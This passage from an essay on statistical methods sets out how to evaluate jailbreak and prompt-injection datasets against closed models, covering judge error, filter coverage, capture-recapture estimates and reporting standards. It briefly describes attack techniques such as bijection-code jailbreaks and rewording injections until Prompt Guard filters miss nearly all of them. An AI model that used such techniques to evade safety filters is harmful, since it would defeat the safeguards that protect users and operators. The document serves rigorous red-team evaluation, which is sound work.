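Here m is the average number of attacks per template, and ρ is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between templates. ρ ranges from 0, where sharing a template makes no difference, to 1, where all the attacks from a template succeed or all of them fail. Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the effective number of independent tests. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

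The evaluator's sample has about ten attacks per template. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the interval of 10% to 18% widens to about 9% to 20%.

For a clean result, the same correction raises the upper limit. Kaur warns that dividing is only an approximation here, because the exact formula needs a whole number of independent tries, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own success rate. These are the upper limits for no successes in 300 attacks, calculated both ways:

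| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of tests | Upper limit by the rule of three | Upper limit by the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 30 | 10.0% | 9.5% |

The evaluator can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because every attack failed and the outcomes don't vary. They could use a value estimated on another model where some of the attacks work, but the templates might behave differently there. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and treat the test as 30 tries, which gives an upper limit of about 10% instead of 1%.

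Many datasets don't have clean templates, because their attacks combine the same techniques in different ways. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methodology paper for FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, compares attacks by the techniques they combine. It ignores techniques that every attack uses, then scores each pair by the share of the remaining techniques that both contain. With equal weights, the effective number of n attacks is n² divided by the sum of all the pairwise scores, including each attack's score of 1 with itself. Suppose two of three attacks have a score of 0.5 with each other and nothing in common with the third. The scores add up to 4, since the 0.5 counts once for each attack in the pair, so the effective number is 9/4, or 2.25. You can calculate this before running any tests, but attacks with similar techniques don't always succeed or fail together.

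Repeated tries create the same problem, because sending each of the 300 attacks five times produces 1,500 answers but not 1,500 independent tests. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and for four of them, at least one answer was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the share of harmful answers, because the report omits how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the answers were harmful, so the five answers to a prompt were clearly not independent.

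Adaptive attacks further reduce the number of trials. If an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts that as a single trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, ideally with a different expert.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far, the 14% is only the share of attacks that the judge marked as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues show how this relates to the true success rate, a:

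expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Solving for a gives

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and notes that it requires a judge that does better than random guessing.

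Suppose the evaluator's judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. The corrected rate is then (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 10%, or about 200 of the 2,000 attacks. Correcting both ends of the widened interval gives about 4% to 17%.

When few attacks work, false positives matter most. Even if no attack had worked, this judge would have reported about 15 successes in 300. The evaluator also doesn't know that the FPR is exactly 5%. If they checked 100 failed attacks by hand and found that the judge had wrongly counted five as successes, the FPR could plausibly be anything from 1.6% to 11.3%. The corrected success rate would be 13% at the low end of that range and 3% at the high end, before allowing for the small sample of attacks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty about the judge, and a way to allocate the hand-checking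 that narrows the interval.

A poor judge can make the correction useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the judge's TPR and FPR are close together. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, for example, each one-point change in the measured ASR changes the corrected rate by five points.

In the same paper, Chouldechova and colleagues note that an evaluator can reuse a judge's error rates for another model only if the judge errs at the same rates on both. In their example, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on two models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This could happen if the judge marked 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes on one model, and 90% and 30% on the other. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive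 kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, while such errors were rare on other models. The hand-checked answers should therefore come from the closed model itself.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* makes a simple correction by multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. Precision was about 60% for each of two prompt sources in a first audit, and 48% for one of them in a second. The researchers had only 20 to 24 checked answers per model, too few to correct each model separately, so they used one figure for each prompt source.

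Precision is especially risky to carry over from an open-weight model to a closed one, because it depends on how often attacks succeed. The judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 68% when 10% of attacks succeed, but only 16% when 1% do. An evaluator who measured the judge's precision on a vulnerable open-weight model and applied it to a robust closed one would greatly overestimate the attack success rate on the closed model.

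If the judge reports no successes, the upper limit needs correcting only for successes the judge missed. If the judge catches 80% of real successes (a TPR of 80%), an upper limit of 1% on the reported success rate becomes 1% / 0.8 = 1.25% on the real rate.

After all these corrections, the evaluator has a bound on the transfer rate, but not on the dataset's coverage.

### How much a filter would catch

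Suppose the evaluator also has a filter that catches 95% of attacks like those in the dataset. Attacks on the closed model are missing from the data, so nobody has tested the filter on them. If 60% of the real attacks on the closed model resemble the dataset, the filter's total detection rate is

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × d

where d is its unknown detection rate on the remaining 40%. If it catches none of those, the total is 57%. If it catches all of them, the total is 97%.

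The range is 40 points wide because 40% of real attacks are unlike the dataset. Testing the filter on more stored attacks would make the 95% figure more precise, but the range would stay almost as wide. To narrow it, the evaluator needs either real attacks of the missing kind or an assumption about d. If they assume that the filter catches between 40% and 80% of unfamiliar attacks, the total lies between 73% and 89%. A weaker and more plausible assumption is that the filter does no better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, but this only lowers the upper limit from 97% to 95%.

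The 60% is also uncertain. It describes real attack traffic, which the provider might be able to sample but an outsider usually can't. If the evaluator knows only that the share is between 40% and 80%, the total could be anything from 38% to 98%.

### Holding out whole datasets

An evaluator can look for evidence about d with leave-one-dataset-out testing. They train the filter on every dataset except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each dataset. This imitates an attack from an unfamiliar source better than the usual test, which trains the filter on some prompts from each dataset and tests it on the rest.

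*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on 18 datasets with a total of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The filters were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal representation of a prompt. The provider of a closed model could build such a filter directly, but anyone else would have to run a small open-weight model alongside the closed one. Fomin measured the filters by AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of the filter's training data. With three other open-weight models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

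Six of the datasets contain only attacks. These are the shares that the Llama-based filter caught when each was held out, along with the total detection rate in the invented example if all the unfamiliar attacks were like that dataset:

| Held-out dataset | Attacks caught (%) | Total detection rate in the example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 98.9 | 96.6 |
| AdvBench | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| Mosscap | 79.4 | 88.8 |
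| LLMail-Inject | 71.4 | 85.6 |
| Yanismiraoui | 55.8 | 79.3 |
| HarmBench | 42.8 | 74.1 |

On this evidence, the evaluator might narrow the range from 57–97% to about 74–97%. But six datasets are a small sample of what attackers might do, and the results are hard to predict from the type of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the filter's catch rate was more than twice as high on one as on the other.

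The results also depend on the filter. The Llama-based filter caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while one based on the small Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Evaluators therefore need to test the filter they plan to use, and if it does about as badly as the Qwen-based filter on any held-out dataset, the lower limit goes back to 57%.

Fomin's likely explanation is that the filters partly learned to recognise datasets. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a filter can do well by identifying where a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But removing the features that looked most like dataset shortcuts hardly changed the results, and seven standard ways of making filters generalise better didn't close the gap. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

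Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, took three finished filters, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta, and set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a public set of direct injections. Biswas then kept the thresholds fixed and tried the filters on other kinds of attack. This is a weaker imitation of an unfamiliar source than leave-one-dataset-out testing, because Biswas did not control what the companies had trained the filters on. The shares of attacks they caught still varied enormously:

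| Kind of attack | ProtectAI v2 (%) | Prompt Guard 2, larger (%) | Prompt Guard 2, smaller (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, used to set the threshold | 45 | 47 | 16 |
| Jailbreaks | 86 | 99 | 92 |
| Harmful content hidden in documents | 35 | 78 | 10 |
| Instructions in documents that change the task | 31 | 31 | 3 |

The filters missed more than half of the attacks even in the set that Biswas used to choose the thresholds, so a change in the type of attack can't explain all of the misses. A limit of 1% on false alarms is strict, and the filters would have caught more attacks with a looser one. For injections hidden in documents, though, choosing a new threshold to keep false alarms at 1% on those documents didn't help, and the filters still missed 68% to 100% of the injections.

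If the evaluator's filter caught only 3% of the unfamiliar attacks, the total would be 58%, barely above the lower limit calculated without any assumption.

When Biswas sent the injections to two small Qwen models, the ones that the two larger filters had missed succeeded about as often as the ones they had caught, roughly 40% of the time.

Attackers can also adapt their attacks to the filter. Biswas had a language model reword 91 injections in several ways and kept the versions that each filter scored as least suspicious. The larger Prompt Guard's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%. Rewording also made the attacks less effective, as only 15% of the new versions worked on the Qwen model tested, compared with 38.5% of the originals. Even so, d isn't a fixed property of the filter, and a held-out dataset of old prompts can't show how low a determined attacker could push it. Fomin raises the same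 concern about leave-one-dataset-out testing.

Evaluators can hold out only datasets that have been published. If people tend to withhold the attacks that work on closed models such as Claude or GPT, holding out one public dataset after another measures how well the filter handles unfamiliar public attacks, and the withheld ones may be harder to catch. Fomin points out that the test gives overly optimistic results when the datasets share a method, as many datasets built with open-weight models do.

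### Estimating the total from an overlap

To estimate coverage, the evaluator needs the total number of attacks that would work on the closed model. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then estimate the total from the share of marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate the number of faults in a program from the overlap between two inspectors' findings.

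Suppose the evaluator replays the whole dataset and confirms by hand that 200 of the attacks work on the closed model. A second team searches for attacks directly on the closed model and finds 50, of which five are also among the 200. The dataset therefore contains 10% of what the second team found. If it also contains 10% of everything there is to find, then

total = (200 × 50) / 5 = 2,000

The dataset's coverage would be 10%, and 1,755 working attacks would remain that neither search has found.

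Chance alone makes this estimate rough. With five matches among 50 attacks, the exact 95% interval for the share is 3.3% to 21.8%, which puts the total between about 900 and 6,000.

The rule for deciding when two attacks are the same matters as much. The evaluator could count techniques instead of prompts. If the 200 attacks use 20 techniques, the second team's 50 use 15, and 12 techniques appear in both, the estimated total is 25 techniques and the dataset covers 80% of them. The same two searches can give a coverage of 10% or 80%, depending on what the evaluator counts.

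The more serious problem is independence. The formula assumes that an attack which one search finds is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second search. Let xᵢ be the chance that the open-weight search finds attack i and yᵢ the chance that the closed-model search does. For large numbers of attacks, the estimate comes out at about

true total × (mean of x × mean of y) / (mean of xy)

If the two chances are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the estimate is right on average. If attacks that are easy to find in one search are also easy to find in the other, the mean of xy is larger and the estimate is too low.

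That is the more likely error here. Some attacks are easier to think of, and people searching on a closed model read the same papers as dataset builders, start from the same lists of harmful requests and often try published jailbreaks first. These factors add matches that would occur even if many more attacks existed. If this error occurred, the true total is above 2,000 and the true coverage is below 10%.

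The formula can also overestimate the total if the two searches use very different methods. Imagine that 1,000 attacks work on the closed model, half of them gibberish strings and half in plain language. The open-weight search uses gradients and finds 190 of the strings and ten of the plain-language attacks. The second team writes attacks by hand and finds five strings and 45 plain-language attacks. If each search finds attacks at random within each type, the two will have about three attacks in common, and the formula will give a total of more than 3,000. Estimating the total separately for each type would correct this, but only for types the evaluator knows about.

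A more independent second search would help. The second team could work from its own list of harmful requests, without seeing the dataset or any published jailbreaks. This would remove matches due to copying, but both searches would still tend to find the easiest attacks.

### Attacks that appear only once

A provider with records of real attacks can also borrow an estimate from software testing. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates the probability that a user will meet a defect that testers never reported as s/n, where n is the number of reports and s is the number of defects that appear in exactly one report. The idea is that if many defects have been reported only once, there are probably many more that haven't been reported yet.

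Suppose a provider sorts 400 recorded successful attacks on its closed model by technique, and 12 techniques appear only once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack uses a new technique is 12/400, or 3%. This estimate could help with the filter calculation, which depends on how common unfamiliar attacks are, but it doesn't show how many unknown techniques there are.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call s/n a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of runs, so a provider who wants 95% confidence needs a larger margin.

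The reports also have to come from the people the claim is about. The same formula is already used for fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it automatically generated inputs, but there it estimates how often the fuzzer will find something new, and users may run into quite different defects. Similarly, an evaluator who applied s/n to a dataset from an open-weight generator would estimate how often that generator produces something new. That could be almost never, even if human attackers on the closed model have dozens of other techniques.

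The rate at which people find successful attacks is also a poor guide to what remains undiscovered. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But participants often reused a working template in new scenarios, so successes would keep coming even if nobody was finding new kinds of attack.

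### What no calculation supplies

An evaluator cannot use the replay and the two searches to put an upper limit on the number of unseen attacks without assuming something about those attacks. Suppose exactly 2,000 attacks work on one closed model, and the same 2,000 work on another, along with a million more that are so unusual that neither the dataset builder nor the second team would ever try them. The replay would give the same transfer rate on both models. The two searches would find the same 200 and 50 attacks, with the same five in common, and the estimated total would be 2,000 each time. Any other formula applied to these results would also give the same answer for both models.

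We can set an upper limit on the number of attacks that work on the closed model if we assume that each had at least a 1% chance of turning up in the second team's search, independently of the others. If there were 10,000 such attacks, the team would have found at least 100 on average. It found only 50, which puts the 95% upper limit on the total at about 6,300. But attacks with almost no chance of turning up would violate the assumption, and the second team's results contain no evidence about how many of those there are.

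## What an evaluator should report

Suppose the evaluator with 2,000 attacks from an open-weight model sums up the results in one sentence: "The closed model resists 90% of jailbreaks." They did estimate that 10% of attacks like the stored ones work on it. But the sentence treats these attacks as a sample of everything an attacker might try. A corrected version is longer:

> Open-weight model G wrote 2,000 attacks from 30 templates, and all of them worked on open-weight model S. On 3 September 2026, closed model X received a random sample of 300 of these attacks, once each, through its API with no system prompt. After correction for the judge's errors, an estimated 10% of attacks of this kind work on X (95% interval: 4% to 17%). The dataset contains no attacks developed on X, so the result does not estimate how many other attacks work on X or how often an attacker who adapts to X's answers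 would succeed.

If a second team has searched for attacks directly on X, the evaluator can also report how many of that team's attacks the dataset contained, such as five of 50. These raw counts are safer to publish than an estimate that the dataset covers 10% of attacks on X, which assumes that the two searches were independent.

### What to disclose

Readers can check a claim like this only if they know how the builder made the dataset and how the evaluator used it:

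| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Generator | The model or people who wrote the attacks, and any older datasets the model learned from |
| Source models | Every model on which anyone tested, tuned or selected the attacks |
| Judge | Its name, its definition of success and its error rates on each target |
| Selection | How many attacks the builder tried and kept, and the rule for keeping them |
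| Release | How many attacks the builder withheld, by what rule, and who holds them |
| Closed targets | Version, date, interface, system prompt, tools and any known filters, or a statement that nobody tried a closed model |
| Tries | The number per attack and per goal, and what the success rate divides by |
| Claim | Transfer, coverage, ranking or resemblance |

The choice of denominator can change the success rate fourfold. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants could try an attack several times before requesting a verdict. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports 271,588 attempts, 67,634 requests for a verdict and 8,648 successes. The success rate is 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per request for a verdict.

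The interface matters because the same model can behave differently in different products. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt. Replaying attacks through the API without that prompt could therefore make them look more successful than they would be on claude.ai.

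An evaluator should report how accurate the judge is as well as its name. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance when assessing the results of attacks. Their mistakes inflated the reported success of many attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and, where appropriate, each attack method.

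Even two reasonable definitions of success can produce different success rates. *COPEX* (2026) tested attacks on agents that reach their tools through a common protocol. For one type of attack, a program that checked whether the agent had used the attacker's tool gave a success rate of 60% on all four closed models. A language-model judge, which also considered whether the agent had trusted the tool's output or acted on it, gave 100% on all four.

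Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and that the published code often leaves out the calculation. Without detailed records, these problems often can't be corrected. Dataset builders who withhold prompts to prevent misuse can still publish a table listing each attack's ID number, general type, target, date and the result of every try. Readers could then recalculate the rates without learning how to carry out an attack.

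### Which evidence permits which claim

| Claim | Evidence that permits it |
|---|---|
| These attacks work on these open-weight models | Fresh runs on those models, with a sample of answers checked by hand |
| This attack works on this closed model | One confirmed success, with the version and date |
| A certain share of this dataset works on this closed model | A replay of a random sample, with an interval |
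| The dataset contains most of the attacks that work on this closed model | An independent search on that model, and a rule for when two attacks are the same |
| One closed model is harder to attack than another | Equal effort by attackers working directly on each |
| The dataset resembles real attacks on this service | A sample of real attacks, which usually only the provider has |
| This closed service resists adaptive attack | Skilled attackers working on the complete service, with their time, budget and results |

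A larger open-weight dataset helps with only the first three claims. An evaluator who replays 20,000 stored attacks instead of 2,000 still hasn't searched for attacks on the closed model.

To support the last claim, the evaluator also needs a positive control, such as a service known to be weak that the same attackers can break. The claim should also state the attackers' effort, for example "three experts found no universal jailbreak in 40 hours" instead of "the service is robust", so that readers can check it and compare it with other results.

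Results from direct tests need the same care. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of Anthropic's 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and randomly sampled, attackers could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, at the 95% upper confidence limit. That is a strong result, but it doesn't support a headline about solving the problem.

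### Reporting more than the best variant

Most attack methods have settings, and a paper often reports only the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should publish the success rate of every variant they tested, along with two summary figures:

Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

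Union Coverage = requests that at least one variant breaks / all requests

A VSM of 0 means all the variants did equally well, and a value near 1 means the best one was exceptional. Union Coverage differs from a dataset's coverage because it counts harmful requests instead of attacks.

They proposed this in May 2026 and tested it on three small open-weight models with 100 requests from HarmBench. One method was PAIR, with three templates and up to three rounds of rewording. The other was bijection learning, which teaches the target a substitution code and then sends the request in that code. The rates are percentages:

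| Method | Target | Variants | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 9 | 69 | 39.7 | 0.43 | 88 |
| PAIR | Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75 | 51.6 | 0.31 | 93 |
| Bijection learning | Mistral 7B | 36 | 81 | 15.9 | 0.80 | 100 |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52 | 7.1 | 0.86 | 85 |
| Bijection learning | Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17 | 2.7 | 0.84 | 43 |

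Dataset builders need the full results because the best variant on one model may almost never work on another. The bijection variant that succeeded on 81% of requests with Mistral succeeded on 37% with Qwen3 and 1% with Llama. A builder who kept only the best variant from Mistral would have had almost no attacks that work on Llama, although other variants succeeded on 43% of requests there.

The two summary figures are less reliable than the full results. VSM depends on how many poor variants the researchers include. On Mistral, the six best bijection variants were the ones that left every letter unchanged by the paper's definition, so the "code" was ordinary text. Over those six alone, the mean attack success rate (ASR) is 65.7% and the VSM is 0.19 instead of 0.80.

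Union Coverage rises with the number of tries, even if the variants don't have different strengths. After one round of PAIR on Mistral, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 48%. Three independent tries with those success rates would reach 49%. To show that the variety of templates matters, the researchers would have to compare them with three tries of the same template. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly think that new jailbreaks should have to beat simple repetition.

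One objection is that the best ASR is the right figure to report, because attackers will use whatever works best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal would still report it, but they point out that attackers can also try the other variants. They left out closed models because running so many variants on them would be expensive. For bijection learning, the 36 variants required 3,600 answers from each model. An evaluator could run them on 20 requests with 720 answers, though the results would be much less precise.

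### What current standards ask for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, so it does not require anyone to name the source models of an attack dataset.

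*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The Network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Under the guide, evaluators should document what a benchmark claims to measure, inspect test items by hand where possible, and check automated scoring against human judgement. These rules are sensible for attack datasets too, but the guide does not cover red-team testing or the interpretation of results.

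The Network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that the results hold outside the test. An evaluator using a stored dataset probably can't demonstrate this without naming the source models, but the Network doesn't mention a rule that requires naming them.

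In 2025, NIST named documentation of AI models and datasets as one of two initial topics for a pilot programme that drafts proposals for standards. A useful standard could be short, requiring only that dataset builders name every model they used to write, test or select the attacks and say how many attacks they discarded or withheld. Longer forms may not help much, because evaluators have been slow to adopt documentation they have to fill in by hand.

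AI companies decide what to put in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Some of the 2026 cards are fairly detailed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI named GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming model, as the generator of its direct attacks. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic separated results by product setting in its card for Claude Opus 4.8. In coding, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without added safeguards and 2.09% with them.

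The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why readers need these details. OpenAI reported a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks and an average attack success rate of 3.77% for indirect ones. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reports rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5 on another benchmark. All three figures for Sol could be right, because they come from different attacks and different numbers of tries. Readers would also need to know which models the attacks came from to interpret the tenfold gap between Sol and Opus 5.

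### Small paid replays

The quickest way for an independent evaluator to get evidence about a closed model is to pay for a small replay. Sending 300 prompts once each can put useful limits on a transfer rate, and it costs a tiny fraction of what a full search does. The evaluator should spend the whole budget on a few questions, because splitting it among many leaves too small a sample for each. *COPEX* tested seven types of attack on four closed models, with five scenarios for each pairing of attack and model, so a single scenario could move a result by 20 percentage points. A success rate of three in five has an exact 95% interval of about 15% to 95%.

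Two tools could reduce the cost further. The UK AI Security Institute has released optstop, which ends a test when the estimates are precise or stable enough. An evaluator who stops early should report the stopping rule, because ordinary confidence intervals can be misleading when the results determine the sample size. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few tries per request to predict how many tries an attacker would need to succeed on, say, 90% of requests. The study left out the most expensive models, such as GPT-5.2, so the method still needs testing on them.

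Besides cost, the risk of account bans can keep evaluators from testing a model. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini but not GPT-5, Claude or Gemini Pro, because the researchers feared that the providers would ban their accounts. Others have published replays on models from all three companies, so such work is possible despite the risk. Evaluators should ask the provider for permission first. If they give up on a model because of a ban, they should say so, because readers may otherwise assume that nobody tried.

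### Private tests and government access

Keeping test sets private avoids the objection that publishing attacks helps criminals. An evaluator who has only open-weight attacks could ask the Arena's organisers to test a model on their full set. The results would show whether a model that resists the public attacks also resists those developed on closed models.

Even if the set is private, the provider of a closed model can record the prompts when they arrive and later train on them. The organisers could limit this by using only part of the set in each test and regularly adding new attacks. They could also publish attacks that no longer work on any model in use.

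PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with vision-language models. With a similar programme for attacks, outsiders wouldn't have to trust a private company's tests.

Government institutes can already do more than most evaluators with the data they hold. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that NIST's AI centre will use the Arena's data to advise on future competitions and improve its own security measurements. This helps the public only if the institutes publish some of what they learn. They could compare the secret attacks with well-known public datasets and report how many of the techniques used in those attacks each dataset contains. This would give outsiders an estimate of each dataset's coverage without revealing any secret prompts.

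### Recurring competitions

Competitions provide attacks developed on the closed models themselves, and organisers can keep the attacks current by holding new rounds. The Arena's organisers plan to hold one every quarter, and the newsletter *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) reported that a round with a $40,000 prize pool began in early 2026. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic has replaced an older prompt-injection benchmark, on which its models had almost perfect scores, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. It developed the new set with Gray Swan, the company behind the Arena, and the British and American institutes.

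New scenarios make it harder to compare rounds. If attacks succeed less often in the autumn than in the spring, the models may have improved or the new scenarios may be harder to attack. Organisers could reuse a few secret scenarios in every round and include one older model as a reference, as long as its provider keeps it available.

Competitions are still an imperfect guide to real attacks. The Arena's participants knew more than most real attackers would, so its organisers treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. But participants could not continue the conversation after the agent replied, and the models they attacked had no separate filters. Evidence about a complete service has to come from tests that keep the filters on and allow attacks over several turns.
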